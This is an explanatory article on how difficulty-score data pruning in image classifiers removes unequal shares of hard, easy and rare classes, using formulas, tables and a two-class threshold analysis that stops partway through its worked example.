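# How data pruning can lower accuracy for hard and rare classes

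## What data pruning is and how accuracy is measured class by class

Data pruning means deleting part of a labelled training set, before or during training, with the aim of losing little accuracy. Researchers often call the remaining part a coreset. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "cat" or "truck". The usual method gives every training example a difficulty score, an estimate of how hard it is for a model to learn, then ranks all the examples together and deletes those on one side of a cutoff. Because the ranking ignores class, pruning can remove a much larger share of one class than of another, and accuracy on some classes can fall sharply while the average barely changes.

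Hard classes and rare classes are the main worry. A class is hard if a model trained on the full data has low accuracy on it, and rare if it has few training examples. A class can be one without being the other. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 5,000 training images of every class, so none is rare, but *RCAP* (Hassan, Khare and Paik, 2026) notes that cats and dogs accumulate more training error than the rest. Some pruning methods delete most of the examples of such classes, while others keep many of the examples but still do not help those classes.

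### Why and how researchers prune

The case for data pruning starts from how slowly networks improve with more data. A network's test error tends to fall as a power law in the number of training examples $P$, roughly as $P^{-\nu}$, and the exponent $\nu$ is often close to zero. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drop in error from 3% to 2% that might require ten times as much data, computation or energy (an exponent of about 0.18). Such slow improvement suggests that many examples are redundant, so training on a well-chosen subset might work nearly as well as training on the whole dataset.

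A typical pruning run has five steps:

1. Train a query model, a preliminary network, on the whole training set, often for only a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data).
2. Use the query model to compute a difficulty score for each example.
3. Sort all the examples by score.
4. Cut the sorted list at the point that leaves the desired number of examples.
5. Train the final model, from fresh random weights, on what is left.

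Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, a study of how pruning affects individual classes, write the scoring and cutting in one line:

$$\mathcal{D}_s = \{X : A(\psi, X) \ge \mathrm{quantile}[A(\psi, \mathcal{D}), s]\}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the full training set, $\psi$ the query model, $A$ the score and $s$ the fraction to remove. With $s = 0.3$ on CIFAR-10, the rule deletes the 15,000 images with the lowest scores and keeps 35,000. The fraction removed is the pruning rate (30%), and the fraction kept is the density (70%). The class density is the fraction of one class's examples that is kept. The formula does not require class densities to match the overall density, so a training set cut to 70% could keep 95% of its cat images and 40% of its ship images.

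Four image collections recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, so each class has only 500.
- TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and images shrunk to 64×64 pixels.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

### Difficulty scores

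The most commonly used scores date from 2018 to 2023. These early methods no longer have the best published results. More recent work aims to reduce the computation that scoring requires. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) avoids a complete training run, and *SubZeroCore* (2025) selects a coreset without any training. But studies of class accuracy mostly test the older scores, so readers need to know how those scores are defined.

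The forgetting count comes from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. A forgetting event occurs when a network classifies a training example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. If $\mathrm{acc}_i^t$ is 1 when the network classifies example $i$ correctly at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, the forgetting count is the number of times that $\mathrm{acc}_i^t > \mathrm{acc}_i^{t+1}$. Hard examples have high counts, and an example that the network never classifies correctly is given an infinite count. On CIFAR-10, 31.3% of the images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. Toneva and colleagues could remove 30% of the images, starting with those with the lowest counts, and keep comparable accuracy.

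In the same experiments, Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, and the mislabelled images were among the most forgotten. The images ranked as "hard" therefore include labelling errors as well as unusual but useful pictures, a problem that affects nearly every score.

Finding those errors was the purpose of the area under the margin, or AUM, which Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*. A classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, before it converts them into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the labelled class minus the largest logit among the other classes, and AUM is its average over $T$ epochs:

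$$\mathrm{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{i \ne y} z_i^{(t)}(x)\Big]$$

Easy examples have a large positive AUM, while hard or mislabelled ones have a low or negative AUM. If someone has labelled a picture of a bird "dog", training on that picture raises its dog logit, but training on all the correctly labelled birds raises its bird logit. The bird logit is larger for most of training, so the picture's AUM is low or negative. Pleiss and colleagues used AUM to remove 13% of CIFAR-100, which lowered test error by 1.2 percentage points.

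Hard examples have a low AUM but a high forgetting count, and this difference causes mistakes. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger AUM as harder in its list of baselines, but one of its figures correctly treats low values as hard.

Forgetting counts need a long training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for scores that work after a few epochs, and proposed two. GraNd is the expected length of the loss gradient for one example:

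$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_{w_t}\,\ell(p(w_t, x), y)\big\|_2$$

where $w_t$ are the network's weights at time $t$, $p$ its predicted probabilities and $\ell$ the loss. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change that the example would make to the weights, so a long gradient (a high score) means a hard example. The justification is a bound. Deleting an example from one training step changes the rate at which the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times the deleted example's gradient length. Examples with low scores therefore cannot matter much at that step. Examples with high scores might matter, or their gradients might cancel out.

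EL2N, the second score, is a cheaper approximation. It is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|p(w_t, x) - y\big\|_2$$

Suppose there are three classes and an image belongs to the first. If the model predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the error vector is (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05), which has length 0.12. A prediction of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) gives a length of 1.07. Again, a higher score means a harder image. The maximum is $\sqrt{2}$, which occurs when the model is completely confident in a wrong class. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten separately trained networks. Using EL2N, they could delete half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

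Their original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, which would have greatly reduced the compute needed for scoring. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) found that GraNd scores from untrained networks did no better than random deletion on CIFAR-10 and mostly tracked the size of the input's pixel values. The original result came from a software bug that loaded the latest saved weights when the code requested those from step 0, so the supposedly untrained scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. EL2N held up in Kirsch's experiments, as did GraNd after some training.

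Dynamic Uncertainty measures something different, the instability of a prediction. He, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, record the probability that the model gives to the labelled class at each epoch, and take its standard deviation over a sliding window of $J$ epochs:

$$U_k(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}\big[p_{k+j}(y \mid x) - \bar p\,\big]^2}$$

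where $\bar p$ is the mean within the window. The score is the average of $U_k$ over the windows of a whole training run, with $J = 10$ in their experiments. (Later papers often describe it as a variance.) An image whose true-class probability stays near 0.99 scores close to zero, and so does an image whose probability stays near 0.02. One that alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 scores about 0.32. Neither end of this scale means "hard": the low end holds the very easy and the very hard together, and the method deletes both. That has worked well on average accuracy. With a quarter of ImageNet removed, He and colleagues' model reached 79.54%, against 79.58% with all the data.

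Pictures can be scored by their distance to a cluster centre without a record of training. Sorscher and colleagues passed each ImageNet picture through a network that had learned without labels and treated the network's internal description of the picture as a point in space. They grouped these points into clusters and scored each picture by its cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) to the nearest cluster centre. In a version that uses labels, each class has one centre, the average of its examples. Pictures near a centre resemble one another, while those far from it are considered hard and tend to look unusual.

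Sorscher and colleagues compared how several of these scores rank ImageNet examples. EL2N and two other scores had rank correlations above 0.7, but they found "substantial diversity" across all the scores they compared. An example's difficulty depends partly on the score used to measure it, so a finding for one score may not hold for another.

### Selection rules

After scoring the examples, a pruning method must choose which part of the ranking to keep. Keep-hardest selection, which most of the early papers used, deletes the easy examples on the assumption that they are redundant. Drop-hardest selection deletes the hardest examples on the assumption that many of them are noise.

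Keeping a middle window of the ranking removes some of the easiest and some of the hardest images. Paul and colleagues kept 40% of CIFAR-10 and slid the window along the EL2N ranking. Accuracy rose as the window moved towards harder images, until the window included the very hardest. The best window left out about 500 of these, and it left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels.

Coverage-centric Coreset Selection (CCS), the method of Zheng and colleagues, discards a chosen fraction of the hardest examples and then samples across the remaining range of difficulty. It divides this range of scores into 50 strata of equal width and draws at random from each, with an equal budget for every stratum. If a stratum has fewer examples than its budget, CCS takes them all and divides the unused budget among the other strata. Since easy examples usually fall into a few strata, CCS keeps a smaller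 fraction of them than random selection would, but never deletes them all.

Random selection does not use the scores. It is the baseline that every other rule has to beat. On a large dataset, it keeps nearly the same fraction of every class.

Zheng and colleagues tested most of these rules on CIFAR-10 with forgetting counts. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Selection rule | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
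|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Keep hardest | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Drop hardest | 91.5 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Strata only | 95.2 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| CCS (drop some of the hardest, then strata) | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

Keeping the hardest examples works slightly better than random selection when most of the data remains, but fails badly when little remains. Dropping the hardest examples has nearly the opposite pattern. CCS does best at the higher pruning rates, helped by Zheng and colleagues' search for the best fraction of hard examples to discard, which required extra training.

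Which examples to keep also depends on the size of the original dataset. Sorscher and colleagues analyzed a perceptron, a very simple linear classifier, and found that it is better to keep the hard examples when data are abundant and the easy ones when data are scarce. Their experiments with a deeper network on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch. They suggest that a model with little data has not yet learned the basic pattern, and outliers do not help it do so.

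In their standard form, the score-based rules are class-agnostic. Tsai, Zheng and Prakash (2025) point out in *Class-Proportional Coreset Selection for Difficulty-Separable Data* that this approach assumes difficulty has a similar distribution in every class.

### Static and dynamic pruning

The pruning described so far is static pruning, which selects one subset before the final model trains and uses it throughout training. The deleted data does not need to be stored, and any number of later models can train on the same subset.

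For a single model, though, pruning may not reduce total computation. Dynamic Uncertainty needs one full training run on the full dataset before it can delete anything. EL2N trains ten networks for 20 epochs each, and those 200 epochs equal one complete CIFAR-10 run in the same experiments. Static pruning reduces computation when people reuse the subset, which requires that one network's scores suit another. Hassan and colleagues object that the scores depend on the model. The evidence at moderate pruning rates is more encouraging. Using scores from one type of network, He and colleagues removed a quarter of ImageNet and trained two other types on the rest. Accuracy was 0.13 and 0.4 percentage points lower than with training on everything.

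Dynamic pruning repeatedly selects a new subset while the final model trains, often at every epoch, using quantities such as the current loss on each example. It needs no separate query model, and an example left out of one epoch can return in a later one, but the full dataset has to stay available. *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning* (2021) describes an early version. At each checkpoint, it selects mostly the examples with the highest average loss, plus a small random draw from the rest so that no example stays out merely because its last score was low. Dynamic methods suit training that passes over the data many times. *InfoBatch* (2023), another dynamic method, relies on this repetition and, according to the paper, may need adapting for large language models, which see their data only a few times.

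### Measuring accuracy class by class

Papers on pruning usually report average accuracy, the fraction of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. Class accuracy, also called recall, is the same fraction within one class. If the test set has $K$ classes of equal size and $r_k$ is the accuracy on class $k$, the average accuracy is the mean of the $r_k$. If the classes differ in size, each counts in proportion to its number of test examples, so a rare class has little effect on the average.

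Vysogorets and colleagues report three measures alongside the average:

- worst-class accuracy, $\min_k r_k$;
- the gap between the best and the worst class, $\max_k r_k - \min_k r_k$;
- the standard deviation of the $r_k$ across classes.

Average accuracy can stay the same after pruning even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. In an invented example, a model classifies ten equally common classes with an average accuracy of 90% both before and after pruning. Before pruning, its accuracy is 80% on one class, 91% on eight and 92% on one. After pruning, accuracy on the 80% class falls to 40%, while accuracy on the others rises to 96% for five and 95% for four.

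| Measure | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Gap between best and worst class | 12 points | 56 points |
| Standard deviation across classes | 3.3 points | 16.7 points |

With 1,000 test images per class, the model now gets 400 more images wrong in one class and 400 more right across the other nine, so its average accuracy stays the same.

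More classes make the problem worse. ImageNet's test gives 1,000 classes equal weight, so a class whose accuracy fell from 80% to zero would lower the average by 0.08 points. He and colleagues put the ordinary variation between their training runs at around 0.2 points, so the average would not distinguish the total loss of a class from that variation.

The class-level measures can also mislead. A model with 40% accuracy on every class has a gap and a standard deviation of zero, and a gap can shrink just because the best class got worse, so both should be reported with the average accuracy. The worst class may be a different one after pruning, and worst-class accuracy can miss losses in other classes. If the weakest class stays at 80% while another drops from 95% to 81%, worst-class accuracy does not change. Worst-class accuracy is also noisier than the average because it uses the test images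 of only one class. The simplest remedy is to publish the accuracy of every class before and after pruning, together with its class density.

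## Why one cutoff removes different shares of different classes

Class-agnostic pruning changes the class proportions of a dataset because it applies one cutoff to all classes, even though difficulty scores are distributed differently in different classes. Each class keeps the examples whose scores fall on the retained side of the cutoff, and the share kept is rarely the same across classes.

In symbols, let $p_k(s)$ be the distribution of scores $s$ within class $k$, and let $q(s)$ be the fraction of examples with score $s$ that the selection rule keeps. The class density is then

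$$d_k = \int q(s)\,p_k(s)\,ds$$

Keep-hardest selection sets $q$ to 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it, and drop-hardest selection does the reverse. Random selection uses the same $q$ everywhere, so its class densities stay nearly equal. Under any other rule, class densities agree only if the classes have the same score distribution or their differences happen to cancel. Class density describes how many examples a class keeps, not how accurately a model later classifies it.

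### A two-class example

Suppose two classes have equal numbers of examples, and the scores in each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean score is 0.3 in the easy class and 0.5 in the hard class, so the distributions overlap heavily.

Keeping the hardest half of the data puts the cutoff at 0.4. This is half a standard deviation above the easy class's mean and half a standard deviation below the hard class's, so 31% of the easy class and 69% of the hard class remain. Dropping the hardest 20% puts the cutoff at about 0.59, which removes 7% of the easy class and 33% of the hard class.

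| Selection rule | Cutoff | Easy class keeps | Hard class keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hardest 50% | 0.40 | 31% | 69% |
| Keep the hardest 10% | 0.69 | 3% | 17% |
| Drop the hardest 20% | 0.59 | 93% | 67% |
| Drop the hardest 90% | 0.11 | 17% | 3% |

The scores are the same in every row, so the selection rule decides which class loses more. Switching from keep-hardest to drop-hardest selection, perhaps to remove mislabelled images, shifts most of the loss from the easy class to the hard class. The disproportion grows as the cutoff nears either end of the ranking. Keeping the hardest half retains about twice as large a share of the hard class as of the easy class, and keeping the hardest tenth retains more than six times as large a share.

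Here the two classes are placed symmetrically in the ranking, so a rule that keeps the middle half keeps exactly 50% of each. But the easy class loses mainly its easiest examples and the hard class mainly its hardest, so keeping the same share of each class does not guarantee that the same kind of example survives in both.

Class size affects the share removed even if the scores stay the same. Suppose the hard class makes up only 5% of the data. Dropping the hardest 20% now removes about 54% of that class, compared with 33% when the classes were equal in size. The hard class is too small to supply most of the deleted examples, so most must come from the easy class. This lowers the cutoff to about 0.48, which is below the hard class's median score. With keep-hardest selection, the same downward shift preserves more of the rare class, and keeping the hardest half of the data retains about 83%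 of it.

Classes can also differ in spread. Vysogorets and colleagues analysed a version of the cluster-distance method that deletes every example within a distance $M$ of its own class mean. If a class has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the method removes this share of it:

$$2\,\Phi(M/\sigma) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In their example, one class has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 1. Deleting half of the data requires an $M$ of about 0.46, and the formula then gives a loss of 64% for the compact class and 36% for the spread-out one. The compact class is the easier of the two for their classifier, so this rule, a form of keep-hardest selection, again takes more from the easy class.

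### Why rare classes often score as hard

The example assumed that one class had higher scores. The way networks train gives a reason to expect this for rare classes. Each weight update follows a loss gradient averaged over many examples. A class with 100 times as many examples as another contributes about 100 times as many terms to these averages, so early updates mostly reduce the larger class's loss.

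*A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) studies how class imbalance delays learning of the minority class. Accuracy on that class can fall at the start of training, and the network underfits it for some time after that. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) derives a similar sequence from a mathematical model of gradient descent. Under strong imbalance, training at first follows nearly the same path as training on the majority class alone, and the features of the minority class improve later.

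The effect on scores is easiest to see at the start of training. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes an early stage in which a network's output mostly reflects how common each class is, whatever the input. Suppose 90% of examples are in class A and 10% in class B, and the network gives every image the probabilities (0.9, 0.1). The EL2N score is then 0.14 for every image in class A and 1.27 for every image in class B. The margin used in AUM is +2.2 for class A and −2.2 for class B. Both scores therefore rank the whole rare class as harder before the network has learned anything about individual images. With ten equally common classes, a network at this stage would give every image an EL2N score of 0.95, so no class would rank as harder.

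Scores from later in training reflect both this effect and real differences in difficulty. In *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) averaged EL2N within each class of long-tailed CIFAR-100, where class sizes range from large to very small. Classes with few examples tended to have higher averages.

This pattern is common but not universal. In *Exploring 3D Dataset Pruning*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in collections of three-dimensional objects, where class sizes vary widely. In one collection, ShapeNet55, the largest class has 6,747 training examples and the smallest has 44. The correlation between class size and the scores aggregated by class was +0.64 for the loss and +0.59 for EL2N, so larger classes tended to score as harder. Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore concentrated the selection on large classes. Zhao and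 colleagues report imbalance ratios of about 41 for the loss and 33 for EL2N, against 1.9 for distance to the class centre in the network's internal representation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to how loss and EL2N scores depend on class frequencies in the training data. That does not explain why the direction of the effect differs from the one in long-tailed CIFAR-100. The difference may depend partly on when the examples are scored. A network that trains for long enough can memorise the few examples of a rare class, which then score as easy, while a large and varied class still contains some examples that are ambiguous to the network. If so, the same rare class could score as hard after a few epochs and as easy at the end of training.

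Some evidence suggests that memorisation changes which classes rank high. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UNSEEN* that query models usually score the images they trained on. Once a network has fitted these images, most scores are close together. On CIFAR-10, more than 90% of images had a prediction-uncertainty score close to zero. A cutoff among such scores separates images by tiny differences. On CIFAR-100, image ranks from two runs that differed only in random seed had a correlation of 0.43.

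The paper's remedy is to split the data into four parts, train one model on each part, and have each model score only the images outside its own part. This raised the correlation between runs to 0.92. It also moved most images of the hardest class up the ranking, so keep-hardest selection would take them earlier, while images of the easiest class tended to fall. The share of a class that is kept therefore depends on how the scores were produced as well as on the class and the selection rule.

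### How many examples each class keeps in practice

Sorscher and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, whose classes are similar in size before pruning. To compute their balance score, they picked pairs of classes at random, divided the size of the smaller class by the size of the larger, and averaged the results. A score of 100% means all classes are the same size. In the two-class example above, the score would be 45% after keeping the hardest half and 73% after dropping the hardest 20%.

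On ImageNet, the balance score fell as Sorscher and colleagues pruned more of the data, whether they deleted the easy images or the hard ones, and for every difficulty score they tried. It didn't fall when they deleted images at random. They found the cause by plotting the difficulty scores for each class. In many classes, most images had very low scores, while in others most had very high scores, so a cutoff at either end removed a larger share of some classes than of others. For their main ImageNet experiments, they therefore kept a minimum number of images in every class.

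The balance score measures how unequal the classes have become, but it doesn't show which classes lost the most. With 1,000 classes, it also hardly changes when one class loses most of its examples. Even if pruning deleted one class completely and left the other 999 equal in size, only one in 500 pairs of classes would include the missing class, and the score would still be 99.8%.

Zhang and colleagues measured which classes lost images when they pruned a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet and dropped the 20% of images with the highest EL2N scores. The majority class kept 91% of its images and the minority class kept 58%. The minority class lost images at more than four times the rate of the majority class, so pruning made the dataset more imbalanced. The bias against minority classes persisted as they dropped more of the hardest images.

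One cutoff can remove different shares of different classes even when no class is rare. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the images with the highest EL2N scores in ordinary CIFAR-10 leaves very different numbers of images in different classes, although the classes start out equally large.

In the most extreme case of drop-hardest selection, which comes from computer security, dropping only the hardest 1% of records deletes an entire class. Tsai and colleagues found this when they used AUM to score CICIDS2017, a dataset of about 2.83 million records of network traffic, each labelled as benign or as one of 14 kinds of attack. The deleted class is Web Attack XSS (cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a malicious script in a web page). Benign traffic makes up 80% of the dataset, and the smallest class, Heartbleed, has 11 records.

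A cutoff that removes a small share of the whole dataset can still remove more records than many of its classes contain. One percent of the dataset is about 28,300 records, while the XSS class has 652. The nine smallest classes together have about 21,400, so a 1% cut could in principle delete all nine. The XSS class disappeared because it was small and all of its records happened to lie at the hard end.

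Pruning that keeps the hardest examples tends to remove more of the easy classes and keep more of the hard ones. Vysogorets and colleagues found this with EL2N, GraNd and the forgetting count on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They measured how easy each class was by its test accuracy after training on the full data, then compared that accuracy with the fraction of the class kept when they pruned each dataset to between 10% and 90% of its size.

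Which classes lose most depends on whether pruning deletes the examples with high or low EL2N scores. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring examples, the minority class lost most. Vysogorets and colleagues kept those with the highest scores, and the easy classes lost most. In both studies, the disadvantaged classes ranked near the hard end, where EL2N scores are highest. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that pruning in general removes hard classes, or that EL2N in general protects them.

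Of all the methods that Vysogorets and colleagues tested, the forgetting count had the strongest tendency to remove more of the easier classes, but at low densities it also produced more balanced datasets than EL2N and GraNd did. Both results are possible because the researchers measured the tendency with a correlation, which shows how consistently class density falls as accuracy rises, not how far apart the class densities are. A method can rank the classes very consistently by difficulty and still keep fairly similar shares of them.

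### Why Dynamic Uncertainty can delete whole classes

Unlike the other methods that Vysogorets and colleagues tested, Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the images with the least stable predictions, removed a larger share of the classes with low accuracy when only a small part of the dataset was kept. When they used it with a VGG-19 network to cut CIFAR-100 to 10% of its size, some classes lost all their images, although removing the same share of every class would have left 50 images in each.

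The definition of the score suggests how this happens. If the query model never learns a class, the true-class probability stays low throughout training for most of that class's images, so it has little room to vary. A probability that never rises above 0.1 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.05 over any ten-epoch window, while an image that alternates between low and high probabilities can score several times as much. Only the top tenth of the ranking is available for selection, so images from the unlearned class are unlikely to be chosen.

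Very easy images score low, and deleting them seems reasonable because an easy class has many others like them. Images from a class the model never learns also score low, so they are deleted as if they were uninformative, when in fact the model has failed on them completely. A rule that keeps the hardest images by EL2N would rank these images near the top, because a low true-class probability means a large error.

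Vysogorets and colleagues inferred from the class densities that the method removes images from the most difficult classes to preserve the easier ones. They did not trace the probabilities of the deleted images. The inference fits both the formula and their measurements, but it depends on the query model. With a stronger network or longer training, the model might learn some classes it would otherwise never learn, and their images would then pass through the range where the score is high.

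Newer methods may share the problem. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* combines difficulty with uncertainty, which lets its method find uncertain images earlier in training. But the images it selects are still among the most uncertain, so a class whose probability stays low and steady could also be at risk. According to the paper, score-based selection gives a biased picture of the data at high pruning rates, so its method adjusts the selection to the pruning rate.

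### A coefficient for how much score distributions differ

Since the whole effect starts from differences between score distributions, it would be useful to measure these differences before pruning. Tsai and colleagues propose the Class Difficulty Separability Coefficient for this purpose. Let $P_c$ be the distribution of scores in class $c$, let $C$ be the number of classes, and let $M$ be the average of the class distributions, with equal weight for every class:

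$$M = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c, \qquad \delta_{\mathrm{CD}} = \frac{1}{\log_2 C}\left(H(M) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} H(P_c)\right)$$

$H$ is the Shannon entropy, which increases as a distribution spreads out. If all classes have the same distribution, averaging them adds no spread, and the coefficient is 0. If each class occupies its own range of scores, the average is much more spread out than any single class, and the coefficient approaches 1. The expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable several distributions are, and dividing it by $\log_2 C$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

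Tsai and colleagues calculated the coefficient from AUM scores:

| Dataset | Contents | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | everyday photographs | 0.043 |
| UNSW-NB15 | network attacks | 0.067 |
| DermaMNIST | skin lesions | 0.082 |
| CICIDS2017 | network attacks | 0.114 |
| BloodMNIST | blood cells | 0.280 |
| CTU-13 | traffic from hijacked computers | 0.489 |

They take CIFAR-10's low coefficient as a sign that its classes differ little in difficulty. In their experiments, the two datasets with the highest coefficients gained a good deal of accuracy from selection within each class. But a low coefficient does not rule out severe losses. CICIDS2017 has a coefficient of only 0.114, and a 1% cutoff deletes one of its classes entirely.

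One reason is that moderate differences between classes hardly raise the coefficient. It is about 0.16 in the two-class example above, although dropping the hardest 20% of examples removes more than four times as large a share of one class as of the other. With more classes, the coefficient can be even lower. For example, if ten classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, and their means are evenly spaced with about 1.5 standard deviations between the easiest and hardest, the coefficient is about 0.043, the same as for CIFAR-10. Dropping the hardest 20% of examples would still remove about 42% of the hardest class and 5% of the easiest. CIFAR-10 scores do not follow this pattern exactly, but a coefficient this low is compatible with the uneven selection that Zhang and colleagues observed.

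Another reason is that the coefficient covers the whole range of scores, while a cutoff often acts only on a tail. Suppose that ten equally large classes have identical score distributions, except that a tenth of the examples in one class score higher than everything else in the dataset. Dropping the hardest 1% of the dataset would remove examples only from that class. The coefficient would be about 0.01, because the classes don't differ in the other 99% of the data.

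The coefficient also averages over classes, so one unusual class among many has a limited effect. If nine of ten classes had the same distribution and the tenth did not overlap with them anywhere, a single cutoff could remove the tenth class and nothing else, yet the coefficient would be only 0.14. With 15 classes, as in CICIDS2017, it would be 0.09, which is lower than the value Tsai and colleagues measured. With two classes, complete separation gives a value of 1. Comparisons between datasets with different numbers of classes therefore need care, despite the division by $\log_2 C$.

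Finally, the coefficient ignores class size. Equal weighting keeps benign traffic from outweighing the attacks, but size helps determine where the cutoff falls and whether a class is small enough to be removed entirely. The estimate is also unreliable for tiny classes, because Tsai and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores of each class, and Heartbleed has only 11 records.

The coefficient is therefore more useful for flagging a risk when it is high than for ruling one out when it is low. Anyone who has already computed the scores can check the risk directly, without further training, by applying the intended cutoff and counting the examples left in each class.

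## How the removed examples change a classifier's errors

Pruning changes a classifier's errors largely by moving the boundary between classes. Vysogorets and colleagues analyse this using two classes on a line with one threshold between them. This setting is far simpler than a deep network, but it lets them calculate each class's error exactly and find the class sizes that equalise the two errors. The calculation also shows why reaching those sizes may change nothing if pruning removes the wrong examples.

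### Two classes and one threshold

Each example is a single number $x$. In the easy class, $x$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The hard class has a higher mean, $\mu_1$, and a larger standard deviation, $\sigma_1$. The classifier assigns every example above a threshold $t$ to the hard class and the rest to the easy class. The fraction of each class that it gets wrong, called the class risk, is

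$$R_0(t) = 1 - \Phi\big((t-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big), \qquad R_1(t) = \Phi\big((t-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Raising the threshold lowers the easy class's error and raises the hard class's error, so no threshold improves both.

Let $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ be the two classes' shares of the training data. A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible minimises the average risk, $\phi_0 R_0(t) + \phi_1 R_1(t)$. A small rise in the threshold corrects some mistakes on easy examples and adds some on hard ones, in proportion to how many examples of each class lie at that point. The best threshold is where these numbers are equal, so that $\phi_0 f_0(t) = \phi_1 f_1(t)$, with $f_0$ and $f_1$ the density curves of the classes. Taking logarithms gives a quadratic equation, and the larger solution is the one that minimises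 the risk. If $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the distance between the means and $v = \sigma_1^2 - \sigma_0^2$ is the difference between the squared standard deviations, that solution is

$$t^* = \mu_0 + \frac{\sigma_0}{v}\left(\sigma_1\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2v\log\frac{\phi_0/\sigma_0}{\phi_1/\sigma_1}} - \sigma_0\Delta\right)$$

Someone who cares about the worst class wants a different threshold. Since one error falls as the other rises, the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting $R_0(t) = R_1(t)$ gives

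$$\hat t = \frac{\mu_0\sigma_1 + \mu_1\sigma_0}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1}$$

and both classes then have an error of $\Phi\big(-(\mu_1-\mu_0)/(\sigma_0+\sigma_1)\big)$.

Ordinary training finds $t^*$, but the class sizes can be chosen so that $t^*$ and $\hat t$ coincide. The equalising threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both means. At a given number of standard deviations from its mean, a normal curve's height is inversely proportional to its standard deviation, so the easy class's curve is higher by a factor of $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$. The class sizes have to cancel this factor:

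$$\frac{\phi_0}{\phi_1} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

The more spread-out class therefore needs more examples, in proportion to its standard deviation. If the classes are equally spread out, they should have the same number of examples.

The result also requires the means to be far enough apart. Vysogorets and colleagues derive the condition

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1}\right) > \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0+\sigma_1}$$

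The left side is the accuracy at the equalising threshold, and the right side is the hard class's share of the data. If the classes overlap too much for the condition to hold, a classifier makes the fewest mistakes by assigning every example to the hard class, which is now the larger one. For example, if the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1 and the means are 0.5 apart, the equalising threshold misclassifies 36.9% of each class. A classifier that minimises average risk would instead label every example "hard", because that misclassifies only the easy third of the data.

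### A worked example

Let the means be −1 and 1 and the standard deviations 0.5 and 1. The means are 2 apart, which meets the condition that they be at least 0.65 apart. The table shows the threshold that minimises average risk for each of five mixtures of training data. The last column shows the average error on a test set with equal numbers of both classes.

| Easy to hard examples | Threshold | Easy-class error | Hard-class error | Average error |
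|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −0.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 to 1 | −0.17 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| 2 to 1 | −0.02 | 2.5% | 15.3% | 8.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.5% | 23.5% | 12.0% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% |

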